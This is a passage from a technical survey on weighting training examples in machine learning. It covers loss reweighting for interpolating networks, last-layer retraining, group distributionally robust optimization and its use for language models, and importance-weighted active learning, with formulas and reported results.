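The new loss looks less impressive as a practical remedy. Stopping early with ordinary cross-entropy gave 62.5 percent, almost as good as the best interpolating network in the table. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, stopping early with weighted cross-entropy gave 84.9 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for the best interpolating network in the same comparison.

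With further tuning, the polynomial loss reached 67.3 percent on cats and dogs. Another loss, which multiplies each class's scores by a constant and adds another constant, reached 69.3 percent. Adding constants without multiplying reached 66.9 percent. This is surprising because an added constant is also a fixed shift and should eventually become negligible. Perhaps these networks fitted all their training data but were still far from the limit that the theorems describe.

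### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can also avoid interpolation by training fewer parameters. In last-layer retraining, the developer freezes all but the final linear layer of a trained network and fits that layer to new data. The frozen layers turn each input into a list of $d$ features. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies cases where $d$ is smaller than the number of examples, $n$, but not negligible compared with it. The last layer usually cannot separate such data, so weighting the examples still affects what it learns.

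The usual weight for a rare class is the ratio of the class frequencies, which is 4 if the rare class makes up 20 percent of the data. Stromberg and colleagues show that this is too small. They assume squared loss and normally distributed features, and let $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion. If the rare class has frequency $\pi_+$ and the common class $\pi_-$, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

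$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d}{n}.$$

With 100 features and 500 examples, 100 of them from the rare class, the right weight is 7. With very large $n$, the second term vanishes and the weight returns to 4. With only 250 examples, 50 of them rare, the denominator is zero. In general, a finite weight can equalise the errors only if the rare class has more than half as many examples as there are features. Discarding common-class examples also balances the errors, but leaves less data for the same number of features, so both errors are higher than with the best weight.

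To test the formula, Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of image networks. Most of the features were redundant, so they counted only the independent directions that explained 99 percent of the variation. This gave three dimensions for the task of recognising straight hair, which 21 percent of the people in the photographs had. With 20 training examples, the formula gave a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight led to a much lower error for the worse-off class. The formula matched the results less well with 1,000 examples, and the researchers call their way of counting dimensions heuristic.

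### Why weights help when training stops early

Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights because training ends before reaching its limit. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this early phase by training a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to the digits' frequencies, it learned all these distinctions by step 70.

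They explain this with a simplified model that uses squared loss and treats the network's internal representation of each example as freely adjustable. In this model, each distinction between classes has a strength that depends on how many examples support it, and the time needed to learn it is inversely proportional to that strength. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, unweighted training takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, or about 3.2 times as long when $R = 10$. Suitable weights reduce this ratio to 1.13 when $R = 10$ and keep it below $\sqrt{2}$ for any imbalance. With or without weights, the model eventually fits all the labels perfectly.

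The simplified model correctly predicts the order of learning but not the timing. It predicts that the network takes about 1.35 times as long to separate common from rare digits as to tell the common digits apart, but in the experiment it took almost four times as long. The experiment used cross-entropy and a different optimiser, and the model's weights are inversely proportional to the square root of the frequencies. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave other losses, and performance on new data during training, to future work.

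If the weights mainly affect how fast a network learns, longer training can sometimes replace them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) reaches this conclusion for regions of the input space that have too few training examples for their importance. Weights bring the training loss closer to the error of interest, but training without them for long enough can sometimes compensate for the mismatch by lowering the loss everywhere.

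### Which models interpolate

These results best describe classifiers that train repeatedly on a fixed dataset until they fit it, such as the cat-and-dog networks. They do not describe models that see most of their data only once. Each batch is then new, so the model's loss on it measures how well the model predicts fresh data, and memorising earlier examples helps only if they recur. The model still makes errors, and the weights can still affect which ones.

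Large language models are often trained in a single pass through their data, although developers who run short of text may repeat it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares one pass through 96 billion tokens with 96 passes through 1 billion, a setting it describes as prone to overfitting. It tests the effect of removing weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, much as an L2 penalty does. This made ordinary next-token models much worse at predicting new text when the data was repeated, but did no harm in the single pass. Developers who repeat their data many times therefore have a reason to use this kind of regularisation, which can also preserve some effect of the example weights.

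A developer can check how closely a model fits its training data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) subtracts a language model's average loss on that data from its loss on held-out data. In theory, the difference is zero for a model that does not overfit. If the difference is small and the training loss is well above zero, the model is far from interpolating.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can come closer to fitting every training example, but a few epochs may still be too few for the weights to lose their effect, as with BERT. Researchers are still developing weighting methods for language models. *DataFlex* (2026) describes several that weight individual examples, including one that gives more weight to examples with higher loss and reportedly speeds up training and improves final performance.

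## Worst-case training: when the learner's own errors set the weights

When a training method gives more weight to examples with higher loss, the model's own errors determine the weights. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the extreme case, because it minimises the worst-case risk over a set of distributions. The developer chooses this set to cover the conditions in which the model might be used.

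In group DRO, the developer divides the training data into groups, and the set contains every mixture of those groups. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can never exceed the risk of the worst group. The problem can therefore be written in two equivalent ways:

$$\min_{f\in F}\;\max_{g}\; R_g(f) \;=\; \min_{f\in F}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g\,R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the risk on group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are zero or more and add up to 1. The second form describes a game. The learner picks a function, and an adversary then picks the weights that make the weighted risk as large as possible, which means putting all the weight on the worst group. (Disagreement-based regression is also a game of this kind, but its adversary picks a rival function.)

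Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that alternates between the two players. Each step first updates the weights and then the parameters $\theta$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

Here $L_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, estimated from a few examples, and $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. A group with above-average loss gains weight at every step, and the parameters then move mostly in the direction that reduces that group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the current worst group, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the worst-case risk of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches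 the lowest achievable worst-case risk at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

### What happens to the minimizer

In the survey, 90 percent of people say yes to question A and 20 percent to question B. Under squared error, a model that predicts $m$ for both questions has these expected losses:

$$L_A = (m-0.9)^2 + 0.09, \qquad L_B = (m-0.2)^2 + 0.16.$$

The constants 0.09 and 0.16 are the variances of the answers, which no prediction can remove. The rest is the excess loss, the part that a better model could avoid. Suppose A makes up 90 percent of the data. The best single number then depends on the objective:

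| Training minimises | Single number | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.83 | 0.095 | 0.557 |
| Worst excess loss | 0.55 | 0.213 | 0.283 |
| Worst raw loss | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Group DRO, as usually defined, minimises the worst raw loss. If its algorithm starts with the number at 0.83, equal weights and $\eta = 1$, the first update raises B's weight from 0.5 to 0.61 because B's loss is much higher. The number then falls, lowering B's loss and raising A's. The balance point is 0.50, where the losses are equal and the weights are 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B.

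The proportions of A and B in the data affect only the first row. The worst-case answers would be the same whether A made up half of the data or 99 percent of it. They would also stay the same if the pollster added a third question with 90 percent yeses, whereas equal weights on the three questions would give 0.67. With DRO, the developer therefore doesn't need to know the future mix, but still has to choose the groups. Within each group, the proportions of different inputs still matter.

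The raw-loss answer is closer to B's 0.2 than to A's 0.9 only because answers to B are noisier. An error of 0.3 on B gives the same total loss as an error of 0.4 on A, since B starts with a higher loss. A noisy enough group can receive all the weight. Suppose that taxi fares in heavy traffic have a variance of 9 that distance cannot explain, and that the model's squared error on all other rides is below 9. The adversary then puts all its weight on the traffic rides, even if the model already predicts their average fare perfectly, and errors on other rides have no effect on training.

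Using excess loss avoids this problem, but the developer has to know the lowest achievable loss in each group. The developer could estimate it by fitting a separate flexible model to each group, though the estimate would be least reliable for the small groups that worst-case training is usually meant to protect.

Ordinary training with fixed weights of 3/7 and 4/7 would also give 0.50, without an adversary. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, suitable fixed weights always exist when the loss and the set of parameters are convex, but finding them generally requires solving the worst-case problem first. When the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks, such weights may not exist. In the paper's counterexample with two data points, DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

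### A realizable class under an adversary

If the class contains a function that is best at every input, and the groups depend only on the input, that function has the lowest loss in every group. It therefore also minimises the worst group's loss, so the invariance claim extends to weights that an adversary chooses.

The solution may not be unique, however. A model with one number per question can predict 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. Its worst raw loss is then 0.16, on B, and no model can do better on B. A's loss stays at or below 0.16 for any prediction between about 0.64 and 1, so all these predictions are equally good by the worst-case standard. This is because the adversary gives A zero weight at the solution. In practice, A's number depends on how far training moved it before A's weight faded. Minimising the worst excess loss leaves only one solution, 0.9 and 0.2.

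Like the original claim, the extension fails if the groups depend on the output. Suppose the pollster asks only question A and groups people by whether they answer yes or no. The squared losses are $(1-m)^2$ and $m^2$, and the larger of the two is smallest at $m = 0.5$. Many applications of group DRO define groups partly by the label, so they can shift predicted probabilities in this way. The shift matters less when the input nearly determines the label, as in a clear photograph of a bird.

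### When the adversary can reweight every example

A developer may not know enough to define groups. An older form of DRO needs no groups and lets the adversary reweight each example separately, as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the training distribution. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that the freedom to reweight individual examples largely defeats the purpose of DRO in classification.

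The simplest result concerns the error rate, which counts each example as either right or wrong. The adversary's best strategy is to put as much weight as it can on the wrong ones. If it can at most triple an example's weight, a classifier that is wrong on 10 percent of the training data has a worst-case error of 30 percent, and one that is wrong on 20 percent has a worst-case error of 60 percent. The worst-case error depends only on how many examples are wrong, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error until it reaches 100 percent and they tie. This holds for any model class, so a developer who selects models by worst-case error will choose the one with the lowest ordinary error.

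For smooth losses such as cross-entropy, Hu and colleagues prove that if the model class contains every function, some solution of the worst-case problem makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. For a limited class with a single output score, they prove only that a solution of the worst-case problem is also a stationary point, where the slope is zero, of ordinary unweighted training with a steeper loss. Changing the loss can change which errors a limited model still makes, so the result may differ from the ordinary classifier. But a steeper loss mainly increases the influence of outliers, including mislabelled examples, and has no particular connection to the shifts the developer is worried about.

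In regression, where training and evaluation can use the same loss, the steeper loss can provide robustness. But Hu and colleagues warn that a few outliers could dominate the result.

Their remedy for classification is to tie the weights together within groups, which could be classes, subcategories, or the times and places of data collection. For one common measure of the distance between distributions, and a small enough limit $\delta$ on it, the worst-case risk is then

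$$R(f) + \sqrt{\delta}\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_g p_g\,(R_g(f)-R(f))^2},$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training data. The second term is $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of the group risks. With two equally large groups, error rates of 5 and 25 percent, and $\delta = 0.5$, the worst-case error is 15 + 7.1, or about 22 percent. Increasing $\delta$ puts more emphasis on making the groups' error rates equal.

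They compared the methods using linear models on eight datasets, four of which they grouped in two ways. Grouped DRO lowered the worst-case error in 11 of the 12 comparisons but also raised the average error in 11. On one dataset, the worst-case error fell from 36.6 to 22.5 percent while the average error rose from 14.3 to 19.3 percent. With a different grouping of the same data, the worst-case error fell by 9 points and the average error nearly doubled, from 17.5 to 34.2 percent. DRO without groups usually did worse than ordinary training on both measures.

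### Networks that fit every group

As the theorem on generalised reweighting suggests, the adversary has little to work with in a network that fits all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested what this means for accuracy on new data, using three datasets with a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most training examples but does not determine the label:

- Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
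- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model sorts by hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model judges whether the first implies, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. Pairs with words like "never" are usually contradictions.

Each combination of label and spurious attribute forms a group. The researchers fine-tuned standard image networks and BERT, and measured test accuracy in the worst group, in percent:

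| Training | Waterbirds: ordinary / DRO | CelebA: ordinary / DRO | MultiNLI: ordinary / DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not reported |
| Stopped early | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

In the first row, nearly every network classified at least 99 percent of every training group correctly. DRO made almost no difference on two of the datasets but helped by 17 points on Waterbirds, although the researchers summarise unregularised DRO as bringing no improvement. Perhaps training ended before the weights had lost their effect.

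The penalties in the second row are 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength and keep the networks from fitting every training example. Under ordinary training, they greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group, from 60.0 to 21.3 percent on Waterbirds. When a network has to make some errors, minimising the average loss places them in the smallest groups, where they raise the average least, while DRO places them outside those groups. For BERT, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping early did.

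When each method's settings were tuned separately, DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI compared with ordinary training. It lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

In the same comparison, fixed weights inversely proportional to group size came close to DRO on the image datasets, with 88.0 percent against 91.4 on Waterbirds and 83.3 against 88.9 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, however, they reached only 64.8 percent, below both ordinary training at 66.4 and DRO at 77.7. Rare groups aren't necessarily hard to fit, and the fixed weights seem to have emphasized one that the model could already fit, whereas DRO reduces a group's weight once its loss is low.

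Training loss can also be a poor guide to which group will do worst on test data. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, a group of 56 images gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 5,600 gets 0.027, which shifts weight toward small groups. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, but average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

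### Larger models and shortcuts

If a strong penalty helps the worst group by limiting what a network can fit, a smaller network might help too. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training models of different sizes, with weights inversely proportional to group size. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60 percent, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best model used 90 random features and had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, while models that fitted all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4 percent. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every size.

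Their explanation is that a large model tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In their main simulation, 2,700 of 3,000 training points follow the shortcut and 300 contradict it, so a model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise those 300. The genuine features are much noisier. The best rule based on them alone is wrong about 16 percent of the time, so a model that relies on them has to memorise more points, about 480. If half the points contradicted the shortcut, relying on it would mean memorising 1,500, far more than relying on the genuine features. This fits the simulations, in which extra size stopped hurting the worst group when the groups were equally large.

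A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so if it used the shortcut, it would get most of the heavily weighted minority points wrong. The weights therefore push it towards the genuine features. A proof for a linear version of the problem with extreme imbalance shows that a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small one trained with weights stays below one quarter.

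Deleting data works where weighting fails, because it changes how many points the network has to memorise under each solution. Discarding majority examples at random until all the groups were the same size left only 3.4 percent of CelebA. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the small weighted network, at about the same average error. But large models reach their lowest average error when they train on all the data, so a developer who deletes data still gives up some average accuracy.

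*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data that resemble the training data, so a developer who looks only at average error may not notice the reliance.

### Worst-case training for language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods in the later stages of training language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to models learning to solve mathematics problems. The standard method samples four answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above that problem's average. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns essentially nothing from the problem.

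The algorithm groups problems into ten bins by how often at least one of eight recent answers was correct, and moves problems between bins as the model improves. The first of the two methods, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running average of the loss in each bin and gives bins with higher losses exponentially more weight. Using the average rather than the total prevents bins from dominating just because they contain more problems.

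The second method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of sampled answers per problem while keeping the mean at four. Panaganti and colleagues show that the total noise is lowest when the number of answers is proportional to the standard deviation of the learning signal. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, their problems should get two and six answers.

They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and measured how often at least one of eight answers was correct, in percent:

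| Model | Standard training | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Average accuracy also rose on all the benchmarks, so the models did not sacrifice accuracy on easy problems to improve on hard ones, unlike Hu and colleagues' linear models. The results come from each run's best checkpoint, which may make all three methods look better than they are. In a smaller study, accuracy on the worst group of problems rose from 33.9 to 39.6 percent.

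The gains may come more from efficient learning than from changing which errors the model keeps. The invariance claim implies that weighting the problems should not change what a model with enough capacity eventually learns. Rollout-GDRO, which mainly reduces noise, also did about as well as Prompt-GDRO. The main overhead was computation outside the sampling itself. For the 4-billion-parameter model, one stage of each training step took 0.36 seconds with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, up from 0.04. The researchers have not yet tested the two methods together, or tested systematically whether the benefits persist when the kinds of problems change.

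Standard group DRO can also make a language model worse. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine categories, such as shared decision-making, and to mark the words that supported each label. Small batches often contained few or no examples of the rare categories, which made the group losses noisy.

Their method, STaR-DRO, smooths each group's loss over time and lets the adversary give some groups zero weight. It then converts the adversary's weights into training multipliers. Groups at or below the uniform weight, here 1/9, get a multiplier of 1, and groups above it get larger multipliers, up to a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 10 and the researchers' other settings, a group with an adversarial weight of 0.3 would get a multiplier of about 3.8. The researchers call this "excess-only" weighting, but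 "excess" refers to the adversary's weight, not the loss, so the method does not remove the preference for noisy groups. Easier groups also still lose some of their share of the total weight, because only the ratios between weights matter, though the ceiling limits how much they can lose.

These are the scores for the nine categories, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed labels and false ones:

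| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Standard group DRO lowered the score of every model except the largest. STaR-DRO raised scores by 1.1 to 2.2 points for the three larger models and left the smallest model's score about the same, but it also made all four models slightly worse at marking the supporting words, by 0.01 to 0.65 points.

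A lower loss in the hard groups did not guarantee better labels. For the 3-billion-parameter model, standard group DRO reduced the average group loss on held-out data from 0.328 to 0.301 but lowered the category score by 2.1 points. The loss covers every token of the output, including punctuation and formatting, while the score depends only on the final labels. An adversary that weights groups by their loss can therefore shift weight towards groups where the remaining errors hardly affect the task.

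## Active learning: when choosing what to label changes what is learned

A learner can also change the weighting of its training data by choosing which examples to label. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which of many unlabelled inputs to send to a human for labelling, usually those it is most uncertain about. Because the algorithm selects them, the labelled examples can be distributed very differently from the inputs the model will receive in use.

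Suppose 90 percent of future survey questions will be A and 10 percent B, but the learner collects equal numbers of answers to each. The single-number model then learns 0.55 instead of 0.83. Importance weights of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for each answer to A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for each answer to B restore 0.83, but they reduce the effective sample size to 61 percent of the number of labels.

A model with one number per question learns 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B whether the labels are sampled at random or split equally. The equal split helps this model because, with 1,000 labels, it lowers the standard error for B from 0.04 to 0.018 and raises the standard error for A only from 0.010 to 0.013.

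The learner's choice of what to label can depend on the input and on earlier labels, but not on the label it is about to request, which is still unknown. Active learning is therefore a case of covariate shift, so both the invariance claim and the recovery claim apply. If the model class contains the true relationship between inputs and labels, and the chosen inputs are enough to determine it, then choosing which inputs to label does no harm in the limit of many labels.

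### A search that settles on the wrong answer

If the model class is misspecified, active learning can fail even with unlimited labels. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with four groups of points on a line, containing 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent of the data from left to right. The first group is negative, the second is positive, the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth is positive. The model can only set a threshold and classify everything to its right as positive.

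A small random sample will probably contain only points from the two large groups, so the first threshold falls between them, in the third group. The learner then repeatedly queries the label of the point closest to its current threshold. These points are all in the third group, so it converges to the threshold that splits that group correctly. This threshold misclassifies the whole second group, for an error of 5 percent. A threshold to the left of the second group would have an error of only 2.5 percent, but the learner never queries points in the second group because they are farther from its threshold, on the side it classifies as negative.

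If the second group really were negative, the same strategy would quickly find a perfect threshold. With 1,000 points and no noise, about ten well-chosen labels are enough, because each one can halve the range of possible thresholds. The strategy is this efficient because it assumes that the second group is negative, so it does not reveal the error when that assumption is false.

### Importance-weighted active learning

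Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proposed a method that works for any model class. The inputs arrive one at a time, and for each input $x_t$ the learner does the following:

1. It chooses a probability $p_t$, based on the input and everything it has seen so far.
2. With probability $p_t$, it asks for the label and stores the example with a weight of $1/p_t$. Otherwise it moves on.
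3. It refits the model by minimising the weighted loss on the stored examples.

After $T$ inputs, the estimated risk of a function $h$ is

$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t),y_t),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner asked for the label and 0 if it did not. Since $Q_t$ equals 1 with probability $p_t$, the ratio $Q_t/p_t$ averages 1, and the estimate is right on average for every function. This is the recovery claim again, with weights that the learner knows exactly because it chose the probabilities itself.

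The probabilities need a minimum because an input with no chance of selection, like the second group on the line, drops out of the estimate, and one with a tiny chance can get an enormous weight that makes the estimate erratic. If every $p_t$ is at least $p_{\min}$ and the class is finite, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

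$$|L_T(h)-L(h)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{T}},$$

where $L(h)$ is the true risk and $|H|$ is the number of functions. The right-hand side goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the learner converges to the best function in the class even if the class is misspecified. In the worst case, it needs $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary learning. With a minimum of 0.1 that factor is 200, so this theorem provides safety rather than savings.

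In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, Futami and Fujisawa (2026) bound the expected gap between training and true risk. Their bound replaces the size of the class with a measure of how much the final model's losses reveal about which examples it was trained on, but it is still proportional to $1/p_{\min}$.

The savings come from choosing the probabilities well. Beygelzimer and colleagues keep a list of candidate functions whose weighted loss so far is close to the best. For each new input, they set $p_t$, the probability of requesting its label, to the largest difference in loss between any two candidates, over all possible labels. If the candidates' losses are nearly equal whatever the label is, the label would not help to choose between them, so the learner rarely requests it. This rule needs no separate minimum probability. An input with $p_t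 = 0.05$ gets a weight of 20, but the candidates' losses on it differ by at most 0.05, so the weighted difference is at most 1.

With this rule, the final model is about as good as one trained on all $T$ labels. The expected number of labels the learner asks for is at most

$$4\,\theta K\left(L^*T + O\!\left(\sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)}\right)\right).$$

Here $L^*$ is the lowest risk in the class, $\theta$ measures how widely the near-best functions disagree across the inputs, and $K$ depends on the shape of the loss. If some function in the class has zero loss, the first term vanishes and the number of labels grows roughly like $\sqrt T$. If the best function has a substantial loss, the learner may need labels for a fixed fraction of the inputs.

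No active learning method can avoid this in general. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if the best error rate in the class is $\eta$, there are problems for which every active learner needs at least on the order of $\eta T$ labels to match ordinary learning with $T$. At an error rate of 10 percent, active learning can reduce the number of labels on such problems by at most a factor of ten, up to a constant. These problems are hard because their labels are noisy, but persistent errors caused by noise are difficult to distinguish from those caused by misspecification. When the class contains a perfect function, later methods improve on the square root. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes an algorithm whose number of labels grows only logarithmically in that case, as long as $\theta$ is bounded.

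In an experiment on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, a linear classifier trained this way performed about as well as one trained on all 2,000 labels, using less than a third of them. A simpler version, which measured disagreement among ten decision trees and used a minimum probability of 0.1, needed between 40 and 82 percent of the labels on five other datasets. Its error was within 0.8 percentage points of the fully trained model's on four of them and 3.1 points lower on the fifth, which had only 230 test examples. Because these comparisons are all with a model trained on every label, we cannot tell from them how well a random subset of the same size would have done.

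### Choosing from a fixed pool

In most applications, the learner has a fixed pool of unlabelled inputs and picks from it without replacement. Simple importance weights then fail, because an input that the learner has already labelled can't come up again, and later picks represent only what is left. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights that account for this. For a pool of $N$ inputs and a budget of $M$ labels, their "levelled unbiased risk estimator", or LURE, is

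$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = (1-c_m) + c_m\,\frac{u_m}{q_m}, \qquad c_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th input the learner picked, and $q_m$ is the probability with which it picked that input from those remaining. A uniformly random pick would have had probability $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$, because $N-m+1$ inputs were left. If the learner picks uniformly at random, $q_m$ equals $u_m$ and the weight is 1. Inputs that the learner was more likely to pick than a uniform draw get less weight, and inputs that it was less likely to pick get more.

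For example, suppose the pool contains 900 copies of question A and 100 of question B, and the learner will label 100 of these 1,000 copies, tossing a coin each time to choose between A and B. Its first pick gets a weight of 1.72 if it is an A and 0.28 if it is a B. These weights are closer to 1 than the earlier 1.8 and 0.2 because the learner will label a tenth of the pool. If it labelled the whole pool, every weight would be 1 because there would be no selection to correct.

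The correction can also reduce variance. If the learner could pick inputs with probability proportional to their loss, each weight would exactly offset the corresponding loss, so even a single label would give the pool's exact average loss. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a learner that favours inputs with a high expected loss gets part of this benefit.

The estimator is unbiased only if every remaining input has some chance of selection. Many popular methods always pick the highest-scoring input, so they need some randomness, such as sometimes picking uniformly at random. Farquhar and colleagues checked the 15 most-cited papers that used neural networks and built on a well-known active learning method for images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) still describes the problem as "ill-addressed"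 in that field.

### Why the correction did not help neural networks

Farquhar and colleagues first tested LURE on models they had already trained. The uncorrected risk estimate was too high because the learner had picked the hardest inputs, and LURE removed this bias.

They then used the corrected loss for training. For a straight line fitted to curved data, the correction brought the test loss close to the best possible with only a few labels. They also trained a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty with a distribution over its parameters, to recognise handwritten digits. The network had about 80,000 parameters, and the correction made its test loss slightly worse and its accuracy worse still. When they changed the dataset, the type of network or the balance of the classes, the correction either made little difference or made the results slightly worse.

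Farquhar and colleagues explain this by two biases that offset each other. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its risk. Active learning picks difficult examples, and this selection bias raises the training loss. In linear regression, they measured little overfitting compared with the selection bias. In the network trained on digits, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign, and on pictures of clothing overfitting was much larger. They conclude that selection bias can act as a kind of regularisation, and that removing it leaves nothing to offset the overfitting.

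This account is incomplete because training depends on how the estimated risks of different functions compare. Adding the same amount to every function's estimated risk would not change which function minimizes it. For the two biases to cancel usefully, the difficult examples would have to steer training away from the functions that overfit, and measurements of the average bias cannot show whether they do.

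Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. Their networks average the predictions of subnetworks of different depths, with the average initially weighted toward shallow ones. They therefore learn simple functions when labels are scarce and more complex ones as labels accumulate. If overfitting made the correction useless, networks that overfit less should benefit from it.

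In regression experiments, each repeated 40 times, the new networks overfitted less than a standard Bayesian network, and LURE removed the bias from their estimated risk. Murray and colleagues report that selection bias was much larger than overfitting bias on at least some datasets, although one sentence in their paper reverses the comparison. Yet training with the corrected loss had almost no effect on test performance.

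Murray and colleagues suggest looking at bias and variance instead. A trained model's expected error is its squared bias plus its variance, and the two cannot cancel because neither can be negative. Correcting the selection removes some bias but makes the weights uneven, which adds variance. In a flexible network, these changes may roughly offset each other. A straight line has so few parameters that even a small sample determines it well, so the added variance hardly matters. This explanation is a hypothesis, as they did not measure bias and variance separately. They also note that the earlier linear experiments used an almost deterministic selection rule, which fits poorly with the assumption that every input has a real chance of selection.

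The invariance claim offers a simpler reason why the correction would help so little. If a network can closely represent the true function, selecting inputs hardly changes which function fits best, even though it greatly changes the average loss on the selected examples. The estimated risk can then be heavily biased while the learned function is almost unbiased, so correcting the risk would barely improve the function.

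### Choosing inputs for a model that is wrong

Another approach is to choose better inputs in the first place. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) studies Bayesian experimental design, which picks the input expected to give the most information about the model's parameters. If the model is wrong, its parameters have no true values, and the most informative inputs may be unlike those the model will be used on.

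Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_F$ the best function in the class for the intended inputs, and $\hat f$ the trained model. Averaging over the intended inputs, Tang and colleagues split the model's squared distance from the truth into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f_F-f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f_F)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f_F-f^*)(\hat f-f_F)].$$

The first term is the approximation error, which no choice of data can reduce. The second measures how far the trained model is from the best model in the class. The third is positive if the two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative if they tend to offset each other. Tang and colleagues call these effects amplification and de-amplification. If the class contains the truth, only the second term remains.

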